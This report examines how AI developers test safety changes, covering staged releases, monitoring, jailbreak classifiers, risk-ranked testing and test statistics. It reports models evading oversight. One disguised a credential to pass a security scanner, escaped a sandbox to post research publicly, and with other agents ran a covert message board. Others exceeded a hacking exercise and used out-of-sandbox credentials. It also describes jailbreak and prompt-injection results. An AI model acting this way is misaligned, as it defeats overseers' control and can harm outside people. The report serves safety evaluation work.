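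Developers can get some of the benefit of large-scale use before release. OpenAI has a new model answer the user's last message in old conversations, and counts how often the answers go wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests of the method on about 1.3 million conversations, and says it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

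The method also produced one large error that only real use could expose. Some models used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast that GPT-5.4 would do so 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. The rate measured in real traffic after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The paper attributes most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to reduce. Across all the behaviours and models studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5.

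In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rarer failures by estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolating from the most dangerous questions. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a tenfold error is large when the harm is severe.

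None of these methods helps much with a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for. After two years of offering GPT-3 and its successors to outside developers, OpenAI found that misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example, a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. Staff using it under monitoring saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed, such as disguising a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI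 then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

Here iterative deployment worked roughly as its supporters describe. But the replay used the same kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is weak evidence about failures the model had not yet shown. It also took place inside the company, where the AI Futures Project thinks some of the worst risks lie.

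### How a staged release works

A developer usually begins by giving the new version to a small share of users. On the imaginary service above, 1% of traffic is 100,000 conversations a day, enough to find common faults within hours without exposing the other 99% to them. This limited release will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations. It may also miss attacks, because a skilled attacker may not be in the 1% or may wait for the full release.

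The developer then compares the new version with the old one, most fairly by assigning users at random and running both versions over the same days. Comparing this month's figures with last month's is less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it, partly because OpenAI was also altering the system prompt. Even a fair comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and it covers only what the company measures. If the company measures how much users like the answers, a flattering model will look like an improvement, as the sycophantic GPT-4o did with its trial users.

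Monitoring looks for harm directly. Fast classifiers can block a conversation while it is happening. Slower monitors that run afterwards can use larger models and catch more, but too late to intervene. *Clio* (2024) describes a method Anthropic developed to find what the classifiers miss. A model scores how worrying each conversation is, and the system groups similar conversations. A group with high scores and few classifier flags may contain harm that the classifiers missed, while a group with low scores and many flags may contain false alarms. The scores and flags agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, although this comparison treats the scoring model's judgement as the truth.

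Many harms leave no trace that monitoring can detect. Someone who follows bad medical advice may fall ill a month later and never connect the illness to the advice, and someone drawn into a delusion by a chatbot is unlikely to report it as a fault. Privacy rules and technical limits also leave gaps in monitoring. The figures from Williams and colleagues, for instance, exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

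Monitoring also has to be tested, so a company that relies on it to check other changes may only be moving its verification debt to the monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI began bringing in outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its safeguards and monitoring systems, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Before the release starts, the company should decide what result would stop it, because managers who have just launched a product will be tempted to explain away bad news. Setting the threshold is hard for rare faults. Suppose the old version produces one serious failure per 100,000 conversations and the new version handles 100,000 conversations a day. Even if the new version is no worse, chance alone will produce three or more failures on about one day in twelve. A threshold of three a day would cause regular false alarms, while a higher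 one would let real faults continue for longer. For the most serious harms, a single confirmed case may be enough to stop the release.

The last step is rollback, which can be very fast when a company has prepared for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In research, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

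Stopping a model does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's long-running model once escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted a new training method on a public website, despite instructions to share results only inside the company. Staff quickly took down the submission, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The information was harmless in this case. Rolling back a fix also means returning to a version that still has the fault the fix was meant to correct.

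### Anthropic's early adoption of ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had established that the model needed them. These protections guard against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and settling the question would take more time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company acted first to have the protections ready before they might be required and to start improving them. Anthropic expected the first version to be imperfect and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

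The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked users' prompts and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. By then, 405 invited red teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a later public challenge, also against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

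This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the public challenge concerned chemical weapons and tested different classifiers from the ones the company was about to use. The production classifiers were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat.

In automated tests, the release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to biology questions, and 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. Good results against known attacks don't show how a system will handle new ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the ASL-3 classifiers before launch, though the classifiers were guarding an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This bounty and other red teaming turned up a few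 potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to fail sometimes. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it relied on fast repairs to keep the risk low. It could make a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. In one trial, this kind of repair cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly flagged in a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, which would have affected mostly biologists.

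Further testing found deeper problems in a system of the same general design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of these worked on every target question and drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers could exploit the fact that neither classifier saw the whole exchange, so Anthropic designed a replacement that reads answers together with the prompts. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, red teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final version and no universal jailbreak.

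Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite this improvement. However, paid attacks exposed the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic could have continued them before launch. Real traffic was more useful for measuring wrongly refused requests.

Those refusals fell sharply as the classifiers developed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. A later research version raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic said that false alarms in the version it launched in May 2025 had fallen significantly since the research stage and should affect only a narrow range of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest system had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic and needed about 1% more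 computing.

### When the argument holds

Early release makes most sense when the company can reverse the change and will notice if it fails. If a filter refuses too many biology questions, users complain and engineers can loosen it the same day. If the filter misses a conversation about making a pathogen, the company may neither notice the failure nor be able to reverse it, since the person who got the answer keeps it and has good reason not to report it. So even for the same filter, a company can reasonably learn about wrong refusals from real use, but it needs to do much more of its testing for missed attacks before release.

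The argument also assumes that the company won't use the change to justify releasing something riskier. If a model already in public use carries 100 units of risk, a new filter that turns out to remove only half of it still reduces the risk to 50. But a company whose public model carries 10 units might release a stronger one that carries 100 before filtering, because it believes the filter will remove 95% of the risk. If the filter removes only half, the risk rises from 10 to 50.

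ASL-3 partly fails this condition. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections for any model that the company had not shown to be far enough below the danger threshold. Without them, Opus 4 would apparently have had to wait until Anthropic finished evaluating it. The classifiers clearly made Opus 4 safer than the old protections would have, but whether launching with them was safer than waiting depends on how strong they were, which Anthropic knew only roughly. OpenAI's Astra model raises the same difficulty with more at stake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model's hacking abilities require stronger safeguards, so the case for releasing it at all depends partly on those safeguards.

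## The case for testing the riskiest changes first

Companies usually have more changes than their testers can handle, whether they hold a release for testing or check fixes in use. A third view is that if some changes will go untested anyway, the company should choose which ones, and use its testers' time and its computing power where they remove the most risk.

### Why some changes will go untested

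*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, gives a reason to expect the shortage to get worse. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to automate: *c*<sub>A</sub> = *D* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

cost to verify: *c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*

In the first formula, *D* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the company's private data. In the second, *w* is an expert's pay, *t* is the time before the truth about a result is known, and *S* is the expert's experience, which lets them judge sooner. More computing power and data keep lowering the first cost, but neither appears in the second formula.

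Suppose a tester costs $2,000 a day and the effects of a fix take 30 days to show, but an experienced tester can judge it in 10. Verifying the fix then costs $20,000, even if a coding tool cuts the cost of writing it from $5,000 to $50. Hiring better testers may not help, since a tester who works twice as fast for three times the pay raises the cost of verification by 50%.

In the paper, automation counts as safe only if AI costs less than the worker and someone will pay to check its work. These two conditions divide tasks into four kinds.

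| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks in the right-hand column move up into the runaway risk zone. Companies still have a reason to use AI for these tasks, because the companies keep the savings while other people bear part of the losses from failure. The paper also predicts that experts will become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge results.

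The paper concludes that checking will shift from "exhaustive auditing to triage", with expert checks concentrated where failure is expensive for the company, as in healthcare and finance. This should concern safety teams, because a company left to itself will tend to test the changes whose failure would hurt it most, and these may not be the ones that would hurt the public most. The paper's main remedy is to make companies legally liable for the harm, so that they are willing to pay for more checking.

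This argument is theoretical, with no measurements behind it, and it assumes that verification depends on human time. AI testers could weaken that assumption. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are also quick to check however hard they were to produce. The same is true of a few safety changes. For example, a tester can find out in minutes whether an account that has not passed an identity check can reach a restricted feature. The order of testing should therefore depend on how much human time each test takes as well as on how dangerous the change is.

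### Ranking four changes against a fixed budget

To rank its changes, a team estimates how likely each one is to have a serious fault and how much harm the fault would do. The harm depends on how severe it is for each person affected, how many people or systems the change touches, and whether and how fast the company can undo the harm. The team then divides the expected harm by the resources the test needs. *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”*, an August 2026 post on the blog of Foretellix, which makes testing tools for self-driving cars, recommends a similar measure. It says testers should aim to reduce risk as much as possible each week with the fixed resources they are given, whether those are 7% or 70% of a laboratory's total.

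Suppose a team has 10 tester-weeks and four untested changes, with these invented figures.

| Change | Chance of serious fault | Harm from the fault | Expected harm | Tester-weeks for a full test | Expected harm removed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for hacking features | 10% | 300 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Tighter containment for an agent that staff use | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 16.7 |
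| Retrained filter against biological weapons | 5% | 1,600 | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Instruction to flatter users less | 30% | 50 | 15 | 3 | 5 |

The instruction reaches every user and is the most likely to be faulty, but it comes last in the testing order because the company can withdraw it overnight. A failure of the containment or the biological filter could cause permanent harm.

Testing everything would take 18 weeks. If the team starts with the change whose failure could be worst, it spends eight weeks on the filter and one on the identity check, and has too little time to finish any other test. Assuming that a full test finds any fault, this order removes 110 of the 225 units of expected harm.

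If the team instead works down the table, it tests the identity check and the containment in seven weeks. The remaining three weeks are too short to test the filter, so the team uses them to test the flattery instruction and removes 145 units in all.

The team can do better still by spending those three weeks on a partial test of the filter. If a short series of attacks finds half of any serious faults, it removes 40 units, compared with 15 for a full test of the instruction, and the total rises to 170. Short attacks can find serious faults. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, broke an early version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The team would then release the flattery instruction without a full test, watch for complaints, and be ready to withdraw it.

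### Cheap tests for everything

Developers can also use partial tests to decide where to run the expensive ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, says that frequent releases require evaluations that can scale. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations for this purpose, alongside expert-led "deep dives". The deep dives are more rigorous and less frequent, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leaders, similarly starts with low-cost evaluations and adds further measures when a model passes set thresholds.

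Testing the riskiest changes first can save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 100 changes have serious faults, and a quick test flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. If the team thoroughly tests only the 26 flagged changes, it finds 8 of the 10 faulty ones with about a quarter of the work of thoroughly testing all 100.

Two faults still get through. That may be acceptable for changes of tone, but if one of the two is in a filter against biological weapons, the reduction in testing wasn't worth the risk. The most dangerous changes should therefore get the more thorough test even when the simpler one finds nothing. Testers' impressions can also justify more testing, even without a bad score. When expert testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, that should have been enough to prompt a closer look.

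### Mapping what testers have tried

Testers must also choose which situations to try. Foretellix proposes a coverage map, a method engineers use to test computer chips and self-driving cars. Each cell of the map combines a set-up of the model (such as training, evaluation, internal use or public release), a rule the model should follow and a situation it may face. Testers record whether they have tried that combination and whether the model passed.

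If situations vary by six features, each with five possible values, there are 15,625 combinations, too many for any team to test. An earlier post, Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, suggests starting with combinations of two features and choosing the others at random. There are only 375 such pairs of values, and each test covers 15 of them. If failures cluster in one combination, testers can later split it into finer ones. They can also add a feature that nobody had thought of.

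A map also shows how much evidence supports a good score. In the post's invented example, a model acting as a chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5% of its tests, while one acting as a researcher tempted by reputation fails 5.2%. The chief executive's failure rate is about a tenth of the researcher's, but testers had run only 23% of the planned tests for the chief executive, compared with 95% for the researcher.

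OpenAI's published tests appear to have had a gap of this kind. When OpenAI's long-running model disobeyed orders by posting its training method publicly, it was following instructions that came with the task. The Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, says that an explicit instruction from the people in charge takes priority over one found in task material. Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* (2026) found 47 questions on the general order of authority in OpenAI's public tests of these rules. It found none on the clause that settles this case, which covers authority that users implicitly delegate to other material, and none on checking with the user before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it measures its agents' behavior with internal evaluations, so it may have tested these rules privately.

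A map can also improve the test of a fix. Foretellix would vary who gave each instruction, whether the model can undo the action, and how far into the task the conflict arises, rather than replay only past failures as OpenAI did. It would also use scenarios that were not in the model's training, because a model may learn the cases it was trained on and still fail on similar ones.

### The rewind, fix and check loop

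Foretellix uses the map to organise repairs to a model that has learned bad behaviour.

1. Engineers go back to the last checkpoint that they believe is sound.
2. They train it on a few examples for each cell of the map, such as stories in which an AI system handles a similar dilemma well.
3. They test each cell. Where the model fails, they train it on the whole area around the failure and test again.
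4. They run the long reinforcement learning that teaches the model to carry out extended tasks, then repeat the tests, because this training can undo the earlier work.
5. They repair any cells that have got worse. If they cannot, they return to the version from before step 4, fix it there and repeat the reinforcement learning.
6. The company releases the model or holds it back, depending on the results and on how much of the map remains untested.

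AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. The new steps are adding an area to the map for each failure and counting untested cells as remaining risk. This loop can be slow and expensive, especially if engineers have to repeat the reinforcement learning. They could save time by splitting training into phases to catch problems earlier, or by first trying a fix as a small add-on to the model that is easy to remove.

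The first step may be the hardest. Foretellix recounts that OpenAI's agents ran a covert message board inside an internal store of software packages from early May 2026. OpenAI unknowingly wiped the board in July, and the agents rebuilt it within days. No existing test would have found it. A checkpoint from those months could have passed every test OpenAI had and still have been unsafe to restart from.

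Foretellix, which sells this kind of testing, describes its proposal as reasoning by analogy from chips and cars, and the posts report no trial of the full loop on an AI model. The analogy is most convincing for accidental failures, where a failure rate is meaningful. Foretellix accepts that it is weaker against an opponent, because someone who finds the one cell that fails can use it every time. This applies to people attacking a filter and to a model that deliberately deceives its testers, so an AI company would still need red teaming.

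### Registers of open gaps

A company also needs a record of what it has decided not to test yet, or it may forget the gap exists. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose one for scientists who work with AI. Each critical item has a named person who must check it by a set "decision gate." Before the project passes a gate, an accountable person has to settle each open item or explicitly accept it. If an item needs expertise the team lacks, someone from outside reviews it, and the gate stays closed until they finish.

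An AI company could set checkpoints before using a model internally, releasing it publicly or using it to help train its successor. For GPT-5.5, one entry in the list of outstanding checks might have been "UK AI Security Institute has not verified the final safeguards", with a named owner and the release date as the deadline. The owner would have had to arrange a retest or sign a statement explaining why the company could do without one. OpenAI already has part of this process. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

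The register should also list what depends on each item. If a later test shows that a filter doesn't work, the team can find and review every decision that relied on it.

The weakness of such a register is that accepting a gap is much easier than closing it. A manager with a deadline could sign off twenty gaps in an afternoon. An expiry date on each acceptance would at least force someone to review the gap again.

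A ceiling on the total would be stricter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests one for work done by AI agents. It amounts to

work allowed ≤ *X* / (*u* × *d*)

where *X* is the most harm the company will tolerate, *u* is the share of the work that nobody reliably verifies and *d* is the share of that unverified work that goes against what people intended. If *u* is 40%, *d* is 5% and the company will tolerate 1,000 bad tasks a day, it can let its agents do 50,000 tasks a day. If it halves the unverified share, it can allow 100,000, so the rule rewards testing. However, the company can only estimate *d*, because nobody has checked the work it describes.

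### Carrying results over from an earlier model

A company can also save testers' time by relying on results from an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, does this for some of the most serious risks. Anthropic had already run its full set of tests for help with chemical and biological weapons on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In some of these tests, experts attacked the model, and in others, trials measured how much it helped people with weapons-related work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would give only limited help to groups that could not already develop new weapons of this kind.

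For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only the automated tests. It found that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview in this area and repeated the earlier conclusion. It reasoned the same way about whether Opus 4.8 could automate AI research, and wrote that its conclusions about Mythos Preview "carry over directly".

The argument depends on Opus 4.8 being no more capable than Mythos Preview, but two automated tests suggested that it was. In one, the model had to design DNA fragments that get past DNA manufacturers' screening systems. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says it does not rely on this test for its decisions.

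In the other test, the models predicted how well RNA sequences would work. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos Preview over the whole set, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then analyzed the top 5% of sequences separately, because those are the ones a real project would develop. On these, Opus 4.8 scored about zero and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

Both explanations are plausible, and the wider results support them. Mythos Preview did better on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did worse on one. But Anthropic chose the new measure after earlier system cards had reported only the old one, and a company that can reinterpret each unfavorable result will rarely find that its premise has failed. It would be more convincing to choose the measures in advance and run an expert trial whenever the new model does better on any of them.

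Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a developer comparing a new system with an earlier one has to justify that choice, match the tasks and conditions of use, and show with a stated level of statistical confidence that any difference falls within a set margin. Arguments from similarity weaken as the systems or their surroundings diverge.

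Small margins can also add up. If each of ten updates may be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, the last could be 20 points worse than the model that testers examined in full. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing Opus 4.8 directly with Mythos Preview.

Test results from a stronger model are most reliable as evidence about a weaker one when they concern what the model is able to do. If experts could not get dangerous help from the stronger model, they probably won't get it from one that is weaker in every relevant skill. But a small change can undermine this inference. For example, a weaker model that can search the web and run programs may be able to do things that a stronger one without those tools could not.

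Wider access can also create new risks without any change to the model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview but released Opus 4.8 generally, so it had to consider the added risk that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic says it is much less able to monitor use by other organisations than use by its own staff.

Test results about a model's behaviour carry over to the next model less well than results about its ability. Opus 4.8 was more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and better on most measures of alignment. But in several settings it was somewhat easier to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's other safeguards closed the gap in practice, but the company would have missed the weakness if it had relied on its results for Opus 4.7 instead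 of testing the new model.

The EU's Code of Practice applies similar reasoning when it exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark results. The prompt-injection result suggests that capability benchmarks alone would be a poor basis for deciding this.

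### Guesses and neglected changes

The main objection to ranking is that it depends on guesses about faults nobody has found yet. In the example above, the team put the chance of a serious fault in the biological filter at 5%. If the true figure is above 12.5%, a full test of the filter would remove more risk than the chosen plan, and nobody can reliably tell 5% from 12.5% before testing. For example, OpenAI would probably have ranked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o low, since it was a routine change.

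Supporters can reply that any way of dividing limited testing time involves guesswork. A team that tests changes in the order they arrive treats them all as equally urgent, which is almost certainly wrong. A team that ranks changes by risk can check its guesses by testing a random sample of the low-ranked ones. If it expects one fault in 20 such changes and finds four, it should revise the ranking. No ranking would have led OpenAI to look for a message board it had never imagined. Random testing will sometimes turn up a kind of fault nobody was looking for, but only if a tester recognises it.

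Another objection is that low-ranked changes may never get tested. The flattery instruction would go untested this month, and four new changes might outrank it next month. After a year the company could have dozens of untested changes in use, and some of them may interact badly.

A team can reduce this backlog by testing minor changes together. If ten changes each have a 2% chance of a fault, and the faults are independent, there is an 82% chance that all ten are sound. One broad test of the combined system could clear the whole group and would catch some of the interactions between changes. If the test fails, engineers can remove the changes one at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did with its coding assistant's system prompt. A broad test may miss subtle faults, though, so group testing suits only changes that the company can easily reverse.

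A company could also use a careful ranking to make a small testing budget look adequate. The ranking shows how to spend 10 tester-weeks, but not whether 10 is enough. In the example, the best plan still leaves 55 units of expected harm, and another eight tester-weeks would remove all of it. The company should pay for them if preventing about seven units of harm is worth more than a tester-week costs.

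## What limits testing: sample size, computing, people and models that notice tests

Disagreements about untested safety changes often begin with whether more money would clear the verification debt. If a company could buy a thorough test in a few days, it could delay a release until testing finished with little loss, and nobody would need to rank changes by risk. If some faults stay hidden however much the company spends, waiting offers less protection and monitoring the model in use matters more. Extra runs of an automated test are fairly easy to buy, but expert judgement is harder to get, and neither helps much if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

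### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a developer retrains a model to stop it breaking out of its sandbox, runs it *n* times and sees no escapes. If the model really escapes at a rate of *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

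Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no escapes in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the model escapes less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean runs. Failures that rare matter in practice, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some misbehaviour that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored.

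Many real tests are small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If a retrained model completed 43 runs without incident, that would be good evidence of improvement, but it might still misbehave up to 7% of the time.

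Comparing two versions of a model takes a different formula. If one fails at a rate of *p*<sub>1</sub> and the other at *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally safe models will appear different only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The gap between the two rates matters most because the formula squares it, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

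In its November 2026 tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Telling 39% from 3.3% takes about 17 runs per model (an exact calculation gives a few more), but telling 3.3% from 3.1% is nearly impossible because it takes about 120,000.

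A safety team usually wants to know whether a change has made the model noticeably worse, and few people would care which of the two newer models is better by a fifth of a percentage point. If the old and new versions both fail about 3.2% of the time, it takes around 3,800 runs of each to show, with 95% confidence and again with 80% power, that the failure rate has not risen by more than one percentage point.

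All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. But testers often take one idea, such as a password left in a file, and write many variations on it. A model that resists one variation will probably resist the others, so the later runs add little evidence. If each idea has *m* variations and the correlation between their results is *r*, the tester needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many runs. With 20 variations and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10.5 times. The easy comparison then takes about 180 runs per model instead of 17, and the hard one about 1.3 million.

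Repeating the same tests does little to show how a model would do on different ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic averaged the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, over 25 trials. Those 12,500 runs are enough to measure very precisely how well the model does on these problems, but they are still a sample of only 500 problems for estimating how it would do on others. For a model that solves 80% of them, that estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and another 25 trials would barely reduce it.

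Tests of ability can often use large existing collections of problems. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. About 280 independent problems would have been enough to detect that difference. No comparable public archive exists for situations that might tempt a model to deceive its operators, so testers have to write most of those themselves.

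### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Testers can reduce these numbers by choosing their runs carefully. The simplest way is to give both versions of a model the same scenarios and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose one version fails 3.3% of the time and the other 3.1%, but they mostly fail on the same scenarios, disagreeing on only 1%. About 20,000 shared scenarios would then be enough to tell the versions apart, instead of 120,000 separate runs of each.

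Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose they have good reason to think that a model will misuse a password only when it can see the password and has no permitted way to finish its task, and that such situations make up 1% of real tasks. If they run 3,000 such cases and see no misuse, the rate within those cases is below 0.1%, so the rate across all tasks is below 0.001%. Testing tasks at random would take 300,000 runs without misuse to reach the same limit. The saving disappears if the testers are wrong about when the model misuses passwords.

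Testers can take another shortcut when a failure happens in stages. Suppose a serious incident requires a model to find a stray credential, use it and then hide the evidence, and each step has a 1% chance of happening once the model has reached that stage. The whole sequence would happen about once in a million runs, so a tester who ran 9,000 complete tasks would almost certainly never see it. But the tester could save the state of each run that completes a step, then start new runs from there. With 3,000 runs at each stage, about 30 would complete the next step, and multiplying the three rates would probably give an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate. Engineers have long used this method, known as splitting, to study rare breakdowns in other complex systems.

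However, splitting measures only the route the tester has thought of, so it would miss a model that reached the same result another way. It also works poorly if all the later runs start from a handful of similar saved situations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures also cover only kinds of failure that researchers already know how to recognise.

### What the computing costs

Published prices give a rough idea of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. An agent run that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 therefore costs $10.

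Longer tasks cost far more. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the testing of another Anthropic model, Mowshowitz mentions a "$10,000 24-hour study" and complains that no sensible person would let the model sit idle for eight hours of it. The table uses these two prices and assumes independent runs.

| What the testers want to establish | Total runs | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $10,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
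| Whether failure rates of 39% and 3.3% really differ | 34 | $340 | $340,000 |
| That a failure rate is below 1% | 300 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| That a failure rate is below 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 | $300 million |
| Whether failure rates of 3.3% and 3.1% really differ | 240,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 billion |

A leading developer can afford nearly everything in the $10 column, and it pays less than the list price to run its own model. The main drawback for it is that testing uses chips it could otherwise use for training or for paying customers. At $10,000 a run, testing even a modest safety claim becomes expensive, and these long tasks give a model the most time and freedom to do something dangerous.

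Outside testers have much less to spend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the computing needed to measure models' hacking skills accurately is becoming too expensive for these testers. They often have to share a single connection to the model, and the developer controls how fast they can use it, so even a tester with a large grant would hit that limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their tests at length, but neither appears to publish the share of its computing power it uses for safety testing or the total cost of evaluating a new model. This makes it hard to judge either company's claim to have tested enough. If a test is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the company lacked the resources to run it or preferred to use its chips for something else.

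The best-known promise of computing power for safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Because this amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as the company acquired more chips.

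Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The pledge was for alignment research, so OpenAI could have kept it in full without using any extra compute to test its fixes.

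### Experts and long tasks

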